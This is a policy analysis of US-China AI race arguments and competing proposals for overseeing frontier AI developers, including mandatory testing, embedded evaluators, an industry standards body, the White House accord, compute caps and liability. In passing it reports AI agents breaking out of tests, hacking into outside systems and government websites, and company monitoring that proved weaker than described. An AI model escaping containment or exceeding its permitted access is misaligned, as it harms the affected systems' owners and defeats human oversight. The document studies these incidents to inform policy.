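Even people who accept that the US companies are racing may think slowing down would be worse. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". On this view, an authoritarian government that led in AI could use it to dominate other countries, and a US pause would give such a government the lead.

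*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the argument into a formula:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

If ψ is greater than zero, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure while its rival continues. But an accident doesn't reduce security in this formula, so the case for racing is built in.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes safety in its model. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. Countries that race have a safety level of 0.85. If that means an 85% chance of avoiding disaster, and a disaster counts as 0, a country that raced while the other paused could expect at most 0.85, even if it were certain to win. Two equally capable countries that both paused could each expect 1 − W/2, so breaking a mutual pause would benefit a country only if W were greater than 0.3. A government that expects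 the winner to control the world will therefore race, while one that expects a small enough advantage has a selfish reason to hold back.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions whether the advantage would be so large. He agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues. But he argues that Amodei hasn't shown how a small lead in AI models would turn into military dominance, when energy, manufacturing, alliances and the ability to put AI to use also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the US would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those factors.

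The present lead also leaves room for some delay. Amodei says it is rarely more than six to 12 months, and a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that long. The US can try to protect the rest by restricting chip exports and preventing theft of its models, which is one reason Anthropic gave for its delay. Mowshowitz agrees that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

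Whether China would race regardless is also uncertain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing can be self-fulfilling, because a country that sees its rival speeding up is more likely to conclude that restraint won't work. The paper acknowledges that the strongest counterargument is that if a rival is certain to race, most of the danger will exist anyway, and joining in adds only a little. It responds that no rival is certain to race, and that a country which holds back has other ways to stop one that does. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would also make it harder for the US and China to work together on safety research.

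Some research supports keeping a lead while negotiating. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a trailing country that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, so letting it catch up could be dangerous. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the trailing country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries similarly get help with peaceful nuclear technology if they don't build weapons.

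China would have to believe that the US was serious about slowing down. In June 2026, after Anthropic had called for a slowdown, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier. Lifland wants the US to pause AI research before negotiating with China, partly to show that it is serious. Under this plan, if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Semafor reports that the AI Futures Project's plan for a joint US-Chinese pause has drawn criticism from people who want faster development and reject its predictions of disaster. The two governments have taken a smaller step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

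Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks careful companies can make the risks very small, and in September he wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce them. If a few months were enough, the US could slow down alone and stay ahead of China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so on his view the US probably needs an agreement with China.

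## What oversight the comparisons are used to argue for

Amodei and Lifland disagree about pausing AI development, but both want the US government to be able to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. Others want more disclosure, an industry standards body, or only voluntary controls. The evidence trackers have gathered is a good reason to let outsiders see more of what happens inside the companies, but a weaker reason to adopt any particular limit on the pace of development, because nobody knows how much time safety research needs. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main proposals.

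### Disclosure alone

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains why Anthropic had earlier asked for nothing stronger than disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, nobody could say exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He adds a point associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. If developers had to publish their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, lawmakers could use that evidence to write narrower laws later. Anthropic supported the state laws in California, New York and Illinois for these reasons.

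Disclosure is also fairly cheap, and officials can't easily abuse it because they don't decide which models to allow. People who track AI development can identify exactly what information is missing. A stronger law could require companies to publish training compute, the date testing ended, and the differences between internal and public models. California doesn't require any of these.

Outsiders would still depend on the company's own account, and two cases in 2026 show why that isn't enough. METR had to see unpublished records before it could correct OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face break-in or conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

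Amodei also decided that disclosure was no longer enough, but for a different reason. He thinks the risks are now definite enough to regulate directly, and cites the hacking ability of his company's Claude Mythos Preview.

### Compulsory testing and a power to block

Amodei's June proposal is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the US. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report incidents in the four areas.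 The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a more detailed version, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, which also includes spending to help society withstand biological and other threats.

The best argument for this plan is that a company with a close rival is a poor judge of its own model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each made some safety promises depend on what competitors do. If one rule applied to all of them, no company would lose customers to a less careful rival by waiting for its tests to finish. Further evidence is that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing.

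This record supports compulsory testing before release more strongly than it supports a power to block release. An official who blocks a model needs evidence to justify the decision, and the tests often can't provide it. METR's reviewers could give only a best guess about the risk from Anthropic's models, even after reading the unpublished version of the company's report. Test scores can also change greatly with the software around a model. AI testers have nothing like the decades of accident records that aircraft inspectors can compare their results with.

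Officials would therefore have a lot of discretion. Lifland accepts that disputed judgment calls seem unavoidable at present, but prefers them to letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. Amodei would limit the power to the four named dangers and add protections against political favoritism. Basu (2026) calls him a "MAGA bogeyman" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, so he has his own reasons to want those protections.

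Another weakness of the June plan, its focus on deployment, became obvious within weeks. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened while companies were testing their models, so blocking a release would not have prevented them. The plan would give outsiders independent test results for every powerful model on the market, but far less information about models that companies never release.

### Amodei's five principles for a federal law

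In November, Amodei outlined a broader law that would also cover what companies do internally. The table lists his five principles and what each could reveal.

| Principle | What companies would have to do | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and publish serious incidents | What has gone wrong with models that the public can't use |
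| Testing and auditing | Submit models to government agencies or testers they license | Independent results that don't depend on a company's invitation |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside assessors roughly the access of an employee | Whether safeguards work as the company describes |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | When a new model starts to contribute to AI research |
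| Pacing the frontier | Hold back models that pass certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match | Whether capabilities are outrunning safeguards |

He also wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. It would have to follow a defined process, to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the first three principles without reservation.

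The evidence best supports proposals to require that companies give outside evaluators access to their internal models. The most capable models are now often unreleased, so public test scores don't cover them. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily given evaluators access, each on its own terms. A law could require similar access at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI.

The case for a speed limit relies on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. This finding is less certain, and outsiders can't fully check it. Faster progress is a good reason to want more time for testing, but it doesn't show that 60 days is enough or that 90 is too many. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially.

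Enforcing the wait would also be difficult, because it would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities" and someone would have to define that phrase. Suppose the law set the line at five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company improving at 14 points a year could put a new model to work each month, each about 1.2 points above the last, and never have to wait. Regulators could close this loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed the wait, but they would need more precise measurements than the public has.

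Lifland's estimate of the benefit assumes there is no such loophole. He estimates that if the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He calls this a good first step and wants a longer wait.

### A standards body run by the industry

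*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compared Amodei's plan with those published by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's Sam Altman. All three wanted independent tests before release and a single US-led body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the government should have, and only Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block a release outright.

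Hassabis based his model on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees US brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Hassabis's view that funding for an AI equivalent would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry". Large tests need a lot of compute, and the people who can design them are expensive to hire.

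Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a standards body for frontier AI without federal supervision. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they first wanted government oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still unclear.

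Common standards would help trackers compare companies, which choose their own test software and count incidents differently. An industry body could agree on definitions without waiting for Congress, and its engineers would know which measurements are practical.

The evidence is much less favorable to letting the same body judge whether companies are safe. The companies would be paying their own examiner, and a company that disliked the verdict might leave. Meta and SpaceXAI, which got the lowest grades of the five frontier developers in July's AI Safety Index, aren't among the three companies behind the plan. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight two days before news of the plan broke.

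Outsiders could compare test results and incident reports across member companies if the body published them, but without government oversight, nothing would require it to.

### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 include all five frontier developers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the people who signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control over frontier models:

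- Staff monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that it doesn't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

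The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text acknowledges that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

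Supporters can fairly point out that the accord took effect immediately and that even SpaceXAI, the least open of the five developers, signed it. The fourth layer also addresses the risk that executives will dismiss internal safety warnings. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives did this months before its models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them.

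But companies have changed or withdrawn several earlier voluntary promises, which is a reason for doubt. The accord would reveal little to the public, because the reports go to the company's own board. A tracker can check whether a company has named an auditor and set up a committee, but not what either found.

### A pause and negotiations with China

The AI Futures Project argues for the strictest measures. Lifland says its main goal is to prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten humanity's existence until researchers know, with high confidence, how to build it safely. The group wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China.

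To control the pace of AI development, Amodei would hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards catch up, which requires someone to judge whether they have. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could check a cap by measuring how companies use their chips, without having to judge whether a particular model is safe.

One deal that Lifland suggests as an example would have the US and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and bans some dangerous research. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they are being used.

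Anyone who doubts that companies can recognize a dangerous model in time has a strong reason to support this plan. METR thought the risk in July was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and those abilities are growing fast. If safety research needs many years, a wait of 60 or 90 days is far too short. A much longer slowdown would probably need China's agreement.

Trackers can show how quickly capabilities are rising and how long the American lead has been, but not whether safety research needs many years, so their evidence doesn't establish that a pause is necessary. Lifland and Amodei broadly agree about the pace and the lead but reach different conclusions.

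Outside estimates of compute are also too rough to enforce a cap. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI could be wrong by about a quarter in either direction, so a company could exceed a limit by a fifth and outsiders couldn't be sure it had. That estimate covers all of OpenAI's computing, and nobody outside the company can measure the share that goes to research. For an agreement to work, inspectors would need far more information about chips than trackers have now, in China as well as the US.

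The political obstacle is more immediate. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal in October, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. The two governments' hotline for AI incidents is far less intrusive than inspections of each other's data centers would be. The AI Futures Project expects AI to fully automate AI research in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Trump's term lasts until January 2029, so if that forecast is right, the plan depends on changing his mind.

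### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. In a post on X in October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear. He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he thought was hurting startups. On this view, a rich company warns of disaster and then helps to write rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

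Some competitors make a similar complaint. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

Rules can favor the leading developers. If testing and evaluators cost every covered developer $50 million a year, the expense would equal a little over 0.1% of what Anthropic currently spends on compute, but about 10% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million revenue threshold.

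Supporters reply that the proposals exempt small companies. Amodei's testing rule, for example, would apply only above a compute threshold. The threshold protects most startups, but not a company that is just becoming large enough to compete with the leaders. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would help such a company more, and so would letting several testers compete for the work.

Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. His proposals would also bind Anthropic and let the government stop its models. He still has a commercial interest, but that doesn't make his claims about risk false. Over a thousand employees of frontier companies signed the July statement on pacing. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, so its findings are a better basis for a law than any chief executive's essay.

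The charge also has more force against some proposals than others, because a body that the three leading companies design, fund and run is much more open to capture than a government agency with its own testers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company is winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf uses the companies' self-interest to argue against letting the industry regulate itself, while Sacks uses it to argue against new rules.

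Other opponents doubt the danger. Nvidia's Huang said the prediction that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science". But someone can reject that prediction and still want outside testing. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the AI agents that broke out of tests had got into government websites, among other systems.

### Are liability and consumer law enough?

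Companies already have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness, and consumer law forbids misleading claims about products, so some people conclude that AI needs no special rules. Courts look at what happened, so officials don't have to predict the risks of a new technology. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records that no tracker could obtain. States are already using the laws they have. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

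The weakness of this argument is that a company can't pay more than it is worth:

company's expected cost = chance of disaster × the smaller of the damage and the company's value

According to Basu, Anthropic's draft share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. If a company worth $2 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $200 billion. But the company can lose only its own value, so its expected loss is $20 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 billion on removing the risk, even though doing so would prevent $200 billion of expected damage.

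Lawsuits also come after the harm, which is too late in a catastrophe. Mowshowitz thinks liability is vital but insufficient on its own because the incentives are misaligned. He quotes Amodei, who similarly says companies need regulation "in addition to" existing liability. Amodei adds that obeying a new AI law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. If it did, a weak federal law could leave the public worse off than no law.

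### Congress in December 2026

The most developed bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23 with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. The duties would increase with the size of the developer. Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the bill could become the country's first comprehensive framework for frontier AI.

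After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Congress had not passed the bill by early December. Unfinished bills expire when a new Congress begins in January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

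The bill's treatment of state laws may be its most disputed part. The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of different rules in each state. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes an earlier House proposal that would have temporarily overridden state AI laws. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. The dispute matters to trackers because a uniform federal standard could replace the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028. Whether that would help or hurt them depends on how much of the federal audits becomes public.

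Senators have considered stronger measures. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had meanwhile pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

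On the day that the companies signed the White House accord, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass another bill, his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it by objecting, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Lau and colleagues count two AI safety bills that Republican senators blocked this way in September. These objections don't show how a full vote would have gone. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress that month, and Trump remained opposed to regulation.

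Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, but thinks the election could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. Trump can veto bills, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses, so a new law would need his agreement or substantial Republican support. Oversight may change sooner, because committees can hold hearings and demand documents without his approval.

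### Which gaps each proposal would close

The table shows what independent people could find out under each proposal if companies complied. "Partly" means they would see only some of the evidence or would have to rely on the company's own account.

| Proposal | Internal models | Compute | Incidents | Compliance with pledges | Main gaps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | Partly | Yes, if the law requires figures | Partly | Partly | Nobody checks what the company writes |
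| Compulsory testing and a power to block releases | Partly: tests before release | No | Partly: reports in four areas of risk | No | Models that stay internal; research compute |
| Amodei's five principles | Yes, through embedded evaluators | Partly: evaluators could see it, but companies need not publish it | Yes | Yes | No agreed measure of a "significantly" better model |
| Industry standards body | Partly: depends on its testing rules | No | Partly: common definitions, but perhaps no publication | Partly, through certified auditors | Companies that don't join; no known penalties |
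| White House accord | Partly: auditors assess the controls | No | No | Partly | Findings go to the board; no penalties |
| Pause and international agreement | Partly: inspectors would look for banned research | Yes, by tracking chips and their use | No | Yes, for limits on training and research | Secret sites; harm from existing models |
| Existing liability and consumer law | Only if a court orders disclosure | No | Only those that lead to a case | Partly: misleading claims | Dangers that have not yet caused harm |
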